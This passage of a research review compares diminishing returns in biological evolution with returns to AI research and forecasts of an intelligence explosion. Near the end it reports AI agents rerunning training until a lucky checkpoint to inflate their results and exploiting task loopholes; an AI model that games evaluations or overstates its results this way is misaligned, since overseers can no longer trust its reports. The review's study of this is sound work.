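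The evidence for acceleration is weaker than the evidence for growth. Of the 285 skulls, 184 had no estimate of body mass, so Püschel and colleagues drew a value for each at random from the known range for its species. Later species such as Neanderthals also existed for a much shorter time than *Homo erectus*, and rates over short intervals tend to be higher for the reasons given in the section on time intervals.

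Gingerich found that brain size grew in two separate periods, rather than in a steady trend or with a steady acceleration. In 233 skulls grouped into periods of 100,000 years, brain size hardly changed from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million, hardly changed again until 0.7 million, and then grew until about 10,000 years ago. It has fallen slightly since. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* also describes repeated periods without growth. Du and colleagues grouped their fossils into longer periods and did not test a model with four phases, so their result is easier to reconcile with Gingerich's than it seems.

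None of these studies found a long slowdown like the one in the LTEE. Yudkowsky's description of the graph has held up well, but there are doubts about what the graph measures.

### Slower than selection could have made it

Du and colleagues also calculated how fast brains should have grown under steady selection. They assumed that a 1% larger brain leads to 0.28% more offspring, the median strength in a survey of selection on many traits. They estimated from data on living humans that selection this strong would enlarge the brain by about 0.0017% per generation. Over 300,000 years, or about 11,000 generations, that adds up to 20%.

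Growth within lineages was slower than this in every period except 1.7 to 1.4 million years ago. Selection half as strong would be enough to match the average. Du and colleagues think selection for larger brains more likely came in episodes, separated by times when brain size stayed the same or drifted at random.

Gingerich's figures support the same conclusion. Over the whole record, brain size grew by about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. Extrapolating the rates to a single generation gives 0.15 standard deviations, fast enough to produce the entire increase in about 90 generations. The 0.15 figure is probably too high as a measure of evolution, because most of the 98 dates in the sample have only a few skulls, so ordinary differences between individuals look like rapid change.

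If hominins could have evolved larger brains sooner, the fossil curve mostly reflects changes in the best brain size, as with vertebrate body sizes in the previous section, and is little evidence of how hard each further increase was to evolve. The calculation by Du and colleagues cannot measure that difficulty either, because they took the response to a unit of selection from living humans and assumed that it never changed.

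### What the cost of the brain rules out

Let *B* be brain size, *k* the amount of thinking each gram does, and *c* the energy each gram uses. A better design raises *k*, and selection favours the brain size at which the benefit of thinking most exceeds the disadvantage of using that energy.

- **Square-root benefit:** √(*kB*) − *cB* is largest at *B* = *k*/(4*c*²). When *k* doubles, the best size doubles.
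- **Logarithmic benefit:** ln(*kB*) − *cB* is largest at *B* = 1/*c*. When *k* doubles, the best size stays the same.

If the benefit levels off at a ceiling, improvements in design eventually make the best size smaller. The growth of hominin brains therefore counts against returns that diminish logarithmically or faster, provided that better design caused the growth and costs stayed the same. It does not count against square-root returns, which also diminish. Logarithmic returns would also fit if food became easier to get, because halving the cost *c* doubles the best size, 1/*c*.

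These curves describe fitness, so they include every effect a larger brain had on its owner's reproduction. Yudkowsky accepts that they provide little evidence about the returns on brain size with a fixed design. He also considers it plausible that returns have levelled off very recently, given that brains have stopped growing. The width of the birth canal could also explain why they stopped, although some people have unusually large heads and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans.

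A more basic objection is that selection may not have favoured larger brains directly. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, built a model of growth and evolution that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, selection acts on the number of egg-bearing follicles that mature late in development, and brains expand because the same genes affect both. Other models may reproduce the same sizes, but this one shows that an organ that uses a lot of energy can evolve to be larger even if not every increase in its size raises fitness.

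### Testing the floor with numbers

The formulas allow a larger fall in the benefit of each mutation during hominin evolution than Yudkowsky does. He concludes that the benefit cannot have fallen significantly. The table uses a population of 500,000 and generations of 25 years, so the 1.8 million years since *Homo erectus* contain 72,000 generations. The last column shows how many mutations could spread one after another in that time, not counting the wait for each to arise.

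| Advantage | Chance of spreading | Generations to spread | Years to spread | Successive mutations in 1.8 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 | 82 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 219,000 | 8 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million | 0 |

A tenfold fall in benefits is therefore possible, but a hundredfold fall would leave too little time for even one new mutation to spread completely. A tenfold fall, from a 3% advantage to 0.3%, means a mutation has to arise about 170 times on average before it spreads, rather than about 17. Eighty-two successive gains of 3% multiply fitness by about 11, whereas eight gains of 0.3% raise it by only 2.4%.

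How much this matters depends on how many steps had to happen in order. If mutation B helps only those who already have mutation A, selection cannot favour B until A is common. Yudkowsky thinks such chains explain why human brains still look like enlarged chimpanzee brains. But hominins reproduce sexually, so mutations that do not depend on each other can spread at the same time, and a great many can spread during a sequence of eight dependent steps.

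Evolution can also enlarge the brain without any mutation spreading to everyone. Suppose 1,000 genes affect brain size, each gene has two versions, and each copy of the enlarging version makes the brain 0.1% larger. If a 1% larger brain brings 0.28% more offspring, each of these copies has an advantage of 0.028%. A new mutation with that advantage would need about 94,000 generations to spread. But if both versions of each gene start out equally common, selection raises the enlarging versions from 50% to 60% in about 1,450 generations. The average person then carries 200 more enlarging copies and has a 22% larger brain.

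Tripling the brain would take about 1,100 extra copies, but existing variation leaves the average person room for only 1,000, so new mutations would have to supply the rest. The example still shows that brains can grow quickly while each genetic difference has an effect far below the supposed floor. *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise* (2024), a study of ancient DNA, reports that new mutations have rarely swept through the whole population during most of human evolution. The floor therefore applies to an uncommon kind of evolutionary change.

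Even where the floor applies, it limits the reproductive advantage, which can stay high while the gain in thinking shrinks. If people compete to outwit each other, being slightly cleverer than a rival may bring the same reward however clever both are. Yudkowsky makes this exception for sexual selection, in which everyone prefers the partner who seems smartest, and agrees that such rewards would not carry over to a machine working on a scientific problem.

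### Did selection change instead?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano offers a different explanation of why humans pulled so far ahead of chimpanzees. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a forum post that criticises the argument, quotes it at length. In Christiano's view, selection on chimpanzees barely favours making technology, doing science or building up culture. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at these things, but evolution does not select for abilities because they will be useful later. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know. Once circumstances changed and selection began to favour these abilities, they could improve very quickly.

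On this account, the sudden jump shows that evolution had neglected something easy, so it is only weak evidence that intelligence improves in jumps when someone is trying to improve it. Christiano expects AI developers to aim for usefulness all along, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* finds this plausible but far from convincing. Helping others also disadvantages the individual, yet chimpanzees have evolved some altruistic behaviour, perhaps because it began among relatives. Simple forms of culture could have started the same way. The post gives a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture. It also doubts that people would avoid a similar oversight, since AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years.

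Yudkowsky already allows for stronger selection on brains, and even considers that it may have become a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*. If so, the step to *Homo sapiens* might have taken as much selection as all earlier brain evolution.

Yudkowsky replies that this would mostly mean that humans are far smarter than chimpanzees, because a lot of selection produced a lot of improvement. His reply relies on the floor, because extra selection could not have produced much evolution if each mutation had brought little. Since the floor is lower than he supposes, stronger selection combined with moderately falling returns can produce the observed curve, much as it did in the Illinois maize, where oil content rose almost steadily.

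Ancient DNA is direct evidence that selection on humans can change. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for genetic variants that selection had made more or less common. They used nearly 16,000 ancient genomes and found selection on hundreds of genes in the last 10,000 years, according to the Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution*. In *How human evolution has been speeding up*, the anthropologist John Hawks takes this as confirming an acceleration that Hawks and colleagues proposed almost twenty years earlier, and that Yudkowsky discusses.

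The number of genes found to be under selection is a poor measure of how strong selection was, because it depends on the data and the method. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, found only 31 clear signals of selection among 7,244 people from five regions. Many of the genes also have more to do with disease than with thinking.

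*Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* looked at intelligence more directly by calculating polygenic scores, which add up the estimated effects of many genetic variants, for 3,244 ancient West Eurasians. The score for general cognition rose over roughly the last 19,000 years, while a score for variants related to language stayed flat. Such scores cannot show how well ancient people thought. Brain size fell slightly towards the end of this period, so brain size and the cognition score can move in opposite directions.

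Ten thousand years is about 400 generations, or 0.3% of the time covered by the skulls. The ancient DNA makes it more plausible that selection also changed earlier, but it does not show how strong selection was while brains were getting larger. Without knowing that, nobody can convert the curve of brain size against time into a curve of brain size against selection, as breeders can for traits in maize and mice.

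### Cumulative culture

Humans may also have pulled ahead because they began to accumulate knowledge. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* disputes that AI will make a sudden leap in ability like the one humans made. Pope points out that in a species without culture, what each generation learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry improvements forward. Humans can teach, so each generation starts with much of what the last one knew.

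Suppose every generation discovers one useful skill and passes on a share *p* of all the skills it has. The stock of skills grows until losses equal discoveries, at 1/(1 − *p*) skills. The stock levels off at 10 skills if *p* is 90%, 20 if it is 95%, and 100 if it is 99%. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* cites work by Lewis and Laland on the same effect, in which an increase from 90% to 95% doubles the expected life of a skill.

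A small improvement in copying can therefore greatly increase what a species achieves, even if improvements to the brain bring diminishing returns. The timing suggests that culture played a large role in the later gains. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that average brain size peaked at 1,499 ml in the late Paleolithic, which was before the farming and industrial growth modes that Hanson describes. Since then, people have gone from stone tools to computers while their brains have become slightly smaller.

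Culture may have helped cause the earlier growth of the brain, and does not explain it away. Püschel and colleagues say that the acceleration they found is consistent with a feedback between brain size and culture, language, technology or social life. In González-Forero's model, brains expand only under certain conditions, including a difficult environment and what appears to be cumulative culture. If better brains produced more culture, and more culture made better brains more advantageous, then selection for better brains strengthened itself. That would be consistent with accelerating brain growth even if each unit of selection produced less growth.

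Yudkowsky recognises that it is hard to tell how much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees came from smarter individuals and how much came from starting to accumulate knowledge, which a species can do only once. If most of the gap came from starting to accumulate knowledge, it is weak evidence of what a further improvement in the brain would bring.

### Looking back from the only species that could ask

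Intelligent observers exist only where intelligence evolved, so they will always find that it did, however unlikely it was. Yudkowsky summarises a 2012 analysis of this problem by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. If many burglars each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock takes either ten or a hundred hours to open on average, almost all the burglars will fail. The few who succeed will have spent about as long on the hundred-hour locks as on the ten-hour ones, because anyone who spent much longer would have run out of time.

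Similarly, how long evolution took to make a very unlikely step does not reveal how unlikely the step was. However, such steps should be spaced roughly evenly across the history of life, hundreds of millions of years apart. If five of them fell at random within four billion years, a given step would have about a 0.6% chance of coming within five million years after the previous one. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that the few million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* probably contained no such step. This is good evidence against an extremely unlikely step in that period, but it does not show whether the ordinary steps were getting harder.

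Studying our own lineage could also make random change look like a steady trend. Suppose brain size wandered at random in a thousand lineages, and biologists appeared only in the one that ended with the largest brains. Random walks that end at a given value move towards it, on average, in a straight line. Those biologists would therefore tend to find steady growth in their own ancestors even though selection had never favoured larger brains. Du and colleagues found that a steady trend fitted better than a random walk, but their comparison does not correct for the lineage being chosen by its outcome.

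Neanderthals offer a partial check because, apart from some interbreeding, they were not our ancestors. Püschel and colleagues found that their brains grew faster than those of any other species in the study, so brain growth was not confined to our own lineage. But Neanderthals inherited large brains from an ancestor they shared with us, so they are far from an independent case. Two small-brained hominins also survived until late, *Homo floresiensis* (about 430 cm³) and *Homo naledi* (465 to 610 cm³).

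### One lineage and one proxy

*Homo floresiensis* also shows that brain size is only loosely related to ability. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* credits it with making sophisticated tools, although its brain was about the size of an *Australopithecus* brain. Yudkowsky gives a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and IQ among living people, so size accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in IQ. He thinks that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in how the brain works, which cannot be measured from a skull.

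Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, not a hundred times, yet that increase and five million years of better design were enough to produce a species that could reach the Moon. This refutes the claim, made by some sceptics of rapid AI progress, that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more computing hardware.

The shape of the curve is much harder to establish. The hominins between the common ancestor and modern humans are extinct, so psychologists can test only modern humans and, as a stand-in for the ancestor, chimpanzees. Those tests give two points, which fit a straight line, a slowing curve or an accelerating curve equally well.

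## What returns have been measured in AI research?

AI research leaves records of its effort in published papers, staff numbers and spending, whereas nobody recorded how strongly selection acted on hominin brains. Forecasters use these records to estimate *r*, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research input. If AI did all the research on its successors, progress would accelerate if *r* were above 1. Most estimates fall between 0.8 and 2, on both sides of that threshold. They come from years in which computing power also grew quickly, and one correction for this growth puts all the recent estimates below 1.

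### The feedback equation

Most current forecasts of takeoff use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in a whole economy:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *R*^λ

Here *A* is software efficiency. If this year's programs need a third of the computing power that last year's needed for the same performance, *A* has tripled. *R* is research input, such as the number of researchers, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The exponent λ accounts for effort wasted when many people work in parallel. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Clonal interference similarly limits how much faster large populations of bacteria adapt as they grow.

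If *R* stays constant, the solution is

*A* = (1 + β*ct*)^(1/β)

where *c* is the growth rate at the start and *A* begins at 1. When β is above one, this is a slowing power law. When β is between zero and one, each year adds more than the year before, but every doubling still takes 2^β times as long as the last.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling their efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of them. *R* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

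d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^(1+λ−β)

The percentage growth rate is *c* × *A*^(λ−β), which rises as software improves if λ is greater than β. Growth is therefore faster than exponential when *r* = λ/β is greater than one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) instead uses *r* for the exponent of *A* in the absolute growth rate, 1 + λ − β. Both versions of *r* pass one at the same point, but their values generally differ elsewhere.

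Forethought gives an example on each side of the threshold. In both, λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month.

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| β | 1.43 | 0.33 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last, if research input is fixed | 2.69 times | 1.26 times |
| The same, if research input grows with software | 1.35 times | 0.63 times |
| First five doublings, in days | 30, 41, 55, 74, 100 | 30, 19, 12, 7.6, 4.8 |
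| Days until software is 32 times as efficient | 300 | 73 |

Returns diminish in both cases. Even when *r* is 3, a fixed team would need 26% longer for each doubling than for the one before. But progress speeds up when the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, as with Yudkowsky's engineers who run on their own computers. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with takeoff if they are mild enough.

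If λ is at most 1 and the workforce grows only in proportion to *A*, *r* can exceed 1 only when β is below 1. A field in which a fixed team adds less to *A* each year therefore could not accelerate in this way, unless better software raised research input proportionally more than it raised efficiency. That might happen if the systems became more capable as well as cheaper to run.

Takeoff could also start fast and then slow down. If *r* is 0.7, software would become 32 times as efficient in the first 300 days, but the next 32-fold improvement would take more than three and a half years. Forethought compares the first improvement to the present yearly growth in AI capacity from software, hardware and spending combined.

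When *r* is 3, the formula reaches infinity after about 81 days. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and shows that the infinity depends on treating the feedback as continuous. Real systems improve in rounds, because someone has to build and train each new version. If every round takes some minimum time, growth can be faster than exponential but always stays finite. For example, suppose each round adds the square of the system's current ability. Starting from 1, its ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over four rounds. The continuous version of the same rule would reach infinity by the end of the first round.

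Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that large training runs can take three months or more. Developers could shorten them by giving up some gains in ability. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain in training efficiency could cut a run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for building a more capable system.

### Where the estimates come from

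If research input and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, *r* is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of input. For example, if input doubles every two years and efficiency every 16 months, *r* is 1.5.

Forethought collected estimates of returns to research in several fields from the research group Epoch AI, and gave the most weight to computer vision. Epoch measured research input in that field by the number of researchers, and output by the computing power needed to train a program to a given accuracy. Its central estimate of the returns was 1.4. For algorithms in general, Forethought made its own rough estimate of 4 by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by the growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees, which was about 7% a year.

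Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They measured research input by counting the papers in each field. All three central estimates were above 1, and the estimate for language models was the highest.

Ho and Whitfill also tried measuring research input at a single company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. Its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled each year. They weighted computing power at two-thirds of research input and staff at one-third. On a natural-log scale, input then grew by 1.15 a year and efficiency by 1.1, so *r* is about 0.96. For language models, measuring research input by company resources instead of papers cuts the estimate in half.

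| Source | Field | Measure of research input | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Computer vision | Researchers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Forethought | Reinforcement learning | Researchers in the field | 1.6 | |
| Forethought | Computer chess | Research effort in the field | 0.8 | |
| Forethought | Linear programming | Research effort in the field | 1.1 | |
| Forethought | Logic-problem solvers | Research effort in the field | 3.5 | |
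| Forethought | Algorithms in general | Programming jobs and degrees | 4 | |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Staff and computing power at OpenAI | 0.96 | |

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that researchers rarely have frequent measurements of software progress, but chess programs have ratings going back many years. The estimated return for chess is below one, although Forethought considers chess less relevant to advanced AI than vision is.

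Forethought then adjusted these figures by judgement. It allowed up to a doubling for improvements made after the main training, such as better tools and prompts, and perhaps another doubling for new abilities that efficiency doesn't capture. This gave a best guess of 1 to 4. Finally, it lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 to account for fixed computing power.

The most recent calculation, by Chan and colleagues in September 2026, reuses Ho and Whitfill's paper-based estimates, so it is not independent evidence. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, which makes *r* about 1.39. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

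A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas a penalty for working in parallel would make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic, but hope that the data determine the ratio λ/β better than either exponent. Even if the ratio is right, the speed of takeoff depends on the exponents separately. With the same *r* but a λ of 1, β would be 0.72, and the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months instead of 17.

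### Thin data

Counts of papers and staff both leave out ideas from elsewhere. Language models use residual connections, a way of linking layers that came largely from computer vision, but a count of language papers omits that vision research. For this reason, Ho and Whitfill suspect that *r* is higher than it appears. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the AI companies, so including it would lower the measured growth of input. If software doubles three times while the narrow measure of input doubles twice, *r* is 1.5. If a broader measure of input doubles only 1.5 times over the same period, *r* is 2.

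The output data are no better. For most fields, Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they assumed efficiency had grown steadily. An average cannot show whether progress slowed or sped up during the period it covers.

Efficiency gains may also be attributed to the wrong cause. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may come from better training data, and much of the rest from a few innovations that work best in very large systems. Relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change estimates of software progress almost tenfold. If the large gains appeared only because systems kept getting bigger, the historical *r* overstates the returns to expect while computing power stays fixed.

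Most estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a system, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently they can run it. Chan and colleagues have to assume that a system trained with twice the efficiency does the work of twice as many researchers. They allow that smarter systems might contribute more than this, because many mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one brilliant one. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower *r*.

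Ho and Whitfill conclude that experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of the same records. Their proposals include giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how many improvements they find. They also suggest testing whether improvements found in small training runs still work in large ones. The most informative tests would need as much computing power as the largest commercial training runs, so only a few companies could do them.

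### Does research run out of computing power?

The main objection to a takeoff driven by software alone is that AI researchers have to test their ideas, and copies of an AI system can't run more experiments than their computers allow. Suppose research input is proportional to *L*^(1/3) × *K*^(2/3), where *L* is labour and *K* is computing power for experiments. These are the weights Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI. If *K* is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input by only 26%, and the effective *r* is a third of the measured *r*. Ho and Whitfill's highest estimate then falls from 1.9 to about 0.6.

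Under this formula more labour always helps, if less and less. Other formulas impose a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers one that economists often use for inputs that need each other. With equal weights on the two inputs, and both set to 1 today, it is

research input = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is −0.2 and computing power stays fixed, ten times as much labour makes research 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it 10 times as fast, and an unlimited amount makes it 32 times as fast. At that limit, decades of progress at today's pace could still fit into a year or two. When ρ is −1, research can become at most twice as fast.

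Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Whether this removes the bottleneck depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. If experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, efficiency gains reduce the computing power needed for both in the same proportion, and the bottleneck remains. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion in that case. But developers can sometimes learn a lot from small runs. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from systems trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

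In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

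In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) argues that this rules out the most severe bottlenecks but not ones that appear later. The formula above supports this. With a ρ of −1 and fixed computing power, even unlimited labour could at most double the speed of research. With a ρ of −0.2, about 4.5 times as much labour would double it, so a company could see a doubling and still be far from the maximum speed. Davidson, who also co-wrote Forethought's report, considers an intelligence explosion somewhat more likely than before but "far from inevitable".

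### What AI agents can do

The feedback equation assumes that AI does all the research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. If that 26% took no time and everything else went at its old pace, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI can speed up the remaining work too, but tasks that still need people would limit the total gain.

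Inventing new methods seems to be one of those tasks. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that neither had seen. In the human technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent had 3,000 hours of specialised processor time and no internet access. The technique from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for its slower training. The technique from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement.

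Both agents also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If people have to check everything an agent reports, the agent saves less labour than its output suggests.

Newer models did better but still fell short of the original result, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. This suggests that carrying out a known idea was difficult, as well as thinking of one. But the comparison is demanding, because each agent made a single attempt, while the human idea had already worked well enough to publish, and most human ideas don't.

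In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions whose human answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. The same problems appeared with a second model.

Agents do much better when a task has a clear score. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the best known result in a contest to train a small image-recognition network fastest, although the title also mentions its habit of exploiting loopholes in the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models.

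These limits are changing quickly. *ResearchGym* (2026) tested an agent based on the older GPT-5 on five research tasks, and the agent improved on existing methods in only one of 15 runs. Chan and colleagues report that the length of task AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI could do projects that take human experts several months.

### Current forecasts

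Forecasts differ on when AI will do all the research and on what happens afterwards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration METR found keeps compounding. Cotra calls this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the speed-up keeps producing further speed-ups, and the estimates of *r* differ on whether it would.

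In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He had previously expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer. A major reason for the change was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Computers can check proofs, which makes mathematics similar to the tasks that research agents do best, so AI may take longer to do the rest of AI research than its progress in mathematics suggests.

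The researcher Ege Erdil expects a much slower transition. In the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Erdil did not think an intelligence explosion was plausible. In a debate in late November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for the full automation of work.

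## Can a biological rate be carried over to AI?

Forecasters can't take a rate from biology and apply it to AI. The LTEE alone gives values of *r* from less than 0.1 to more than 1.6, depending on how one measures the bacteria's improvement, so it could support either side of the takeoff debate. Biological searches also differ from AI research in how they find improvements, and in whether those improvements help find more.

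### The bacteria's exponent in the feedback equation

When research input is constant, the feedback equation from the previous section gives *A* = (1 + β*ct*)^(1/β). The LTEE's power law, *w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.0950, has the same form. In both, the logarithm of the improvement keeps rising with the logarithm of time, as Lenski and colleagues note for the bacteria.

Purely as an illustration, suppose fitness stood for software efficiency and each generation for a fixed amount of research. Then 1/β would be 0.095, so β would be about 10.5. If λ is at most 1, *r* = λ/β is at most 0.095. Doubling all the research ever done would then produce less than a tenth of a doubling in efficiency.

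With returns this low, reinvestment would hardly matter. Even if AI did all the research and its workforce grew in proportion to its efficiency, each doubling would take 2^(β − 1) times as long as the one before, or more than 700 times as long. If the first doubling took a month, the second would take about 60 years.

The bacteria's λ is far below 1, which would make *r* lower still. LTEE populations with 100 times the normal mutation rate improved only about 1.2 times as fast, which corresponds to a λ of 0.04 and an *r* of 0.004. But much of the benefit of the extra mutations is lost to competition between lineages that can't exchange genes, whereas researchers can combine each other's ideas.

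### The same bacteria on other scales

Fitness in the LTEE is a ratio of growth rates, and there is no reason to treat it as a measure of research ability. Other measures of the same improvement give very different values of *r*.

In the feedback equation, β is the percentage by which *A*'s growth rate falls when *A* rises by 1% and research input stays the same. β can therefore be calculated for any measure of improvement. In the table, λ is assumed to be 1.

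| What counts as *A* | β | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 10.5 | 0.095 |
| Fitness, if every improvement spread at once (*g* = 6) | 6 | 0.17 |
| Gain in fitness since the start | 3.3 | 0.30 |
| Descendants, with food for the ancestor to multiply 100-fold | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Descendants, with food for the ancestor to multiply 10,000-fold | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The second row uses the earlier example of an engineer who adopts each improvement immediately, and the third uses Fink and Manhart's version of the power law. In the last two rows β changes over time, so the table gives its value at generation 50,000 under the original power law. These rows describe the same bacteria at the same moment and differ only in the amount of food in an imaginary flask, yet one value of *r* is below the takeoff threshold and the other is well above it.

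The choice of scale also matters for single mutations. Fink and Manhart found that the definition of fitness can change the size of a mutation's effect, whether two mutations appear to interact, and which mutant ranks highest.

The LTEE's design also prevents most reinvestment. Daily transfers fix the number of generations and glucose limits the population, so fitter bacteria don't get more generations or more cells in which the next useful mutation could arise. The experiment measures the returns to a nearly constant search effort, so it can't show what would happen if each improvement increased that effort.

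### What a valid transfer would need

A biological rate could forecast AI progress only if evolution and AI research found and spread improvements in similar ways. The biological measurements would also need a scale that corresponds to the research an AI system can do. Improvements would have to feed back into evolution about as strongly as they would into automated AI research. The measurements would also have to cover a comparable length of time and amount of improvement. Forethought's examples of takeoff cover five doublings of efficiency, while the LTEE's bacteria have not yet doubled their fitness.

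| Evidence | How improvements arise | What researchers measured | Feedback into the search | Doublings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTEE | Random mutation, no gene exchange | Relative growth rate | Very weak, through mutation rates | 0.8 |
| Computer programs without tasks | Random copying errors | Copying speed | None reported | 2 |
| High-oil maize | People choose parents but not mutations | Oil content | None | 2 |
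| Holstein cattle, 1964–2004 | People choose parents but not mutations | Milk yield | Only through better human methods | 0.8 |
| *Pseudomonas* switch | Random mutation | Rate of one kind of mutation | Yes, for one repeated task | 13 |
| Mammals after the dinosaurs | Natural selection | Body mass | None known | 12 |
| Hominin brains | Natural selection, increasingly alongside culture | Skull volume | Possible, through culture | More than 1.5 |

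Nothing in the table meets all four conditions. Breeding is the closest match for the kind of search, because breeders use records and predictions to decide what to try next, but better maize doesn't make breeders better at breeding. The *Pseudomonas* switch has the clearest feedback, but only for a change the bacteria had already made many times. Hominins may have combined broad feedback with large gains in ability, but skull volume is a poor measure of thinking, and nobody knows how much selection the gains took.

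None of the measurements uses a scale that can be carried over to AI. A computer program that copies itself twice as fast is no better at inventing improvements, so copying speed can't stand in for software efficiency, even though the two look similar.

### A shared shape without a shared rate

A weaker claim would carry over only the shape of the curve. Wiser (2015) suggests that power laws may be a general feature of evolving systems, since digital organisms and bacteria both follow them. But even if AI research followed one too, that wouldn't settle the takeoff question. With constant research input, the feedback equation produces a power law for every positive β, so progress would follow one whether *r* were 0.7 or 3.

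Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, looks for a different pattern shared by biological evolution and AI development. AI researchers often test a new design by removing or altering one component at a time and measuring how performance changes. These tests, called ablations, resemble experiments in which biologists disable a gene. Spiro collected 935 ablations from 161 papers and compared their effects with those of mutations.

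Among the 568 tests that removed a whole component, 68% made the system worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. In the organisms Spiro used for comparison, only 1–6% of mutations were beneficial. The effects of removals and mutations had similarly shaped distributions, both with many small effects and a few very large harmful ones. After Spiro adjusted for differences in average and spread, fruit flies and yeast matched the system most closely. Spiro concludes that the structure of the possible designs determines this shape, while directed search raises the share of beneficial changes.

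The evidence for the match is weaker than it looks, because data on individual mutations were available for only two of the biological cases. Spiro generated artificial samples for the others from published summaries. The similar shape could also be a general property of systems built from many parts. Spiro accepts that modularity alone might explain it, and notes that errors deliberately introduced into ordinary software have a similar range of effects.

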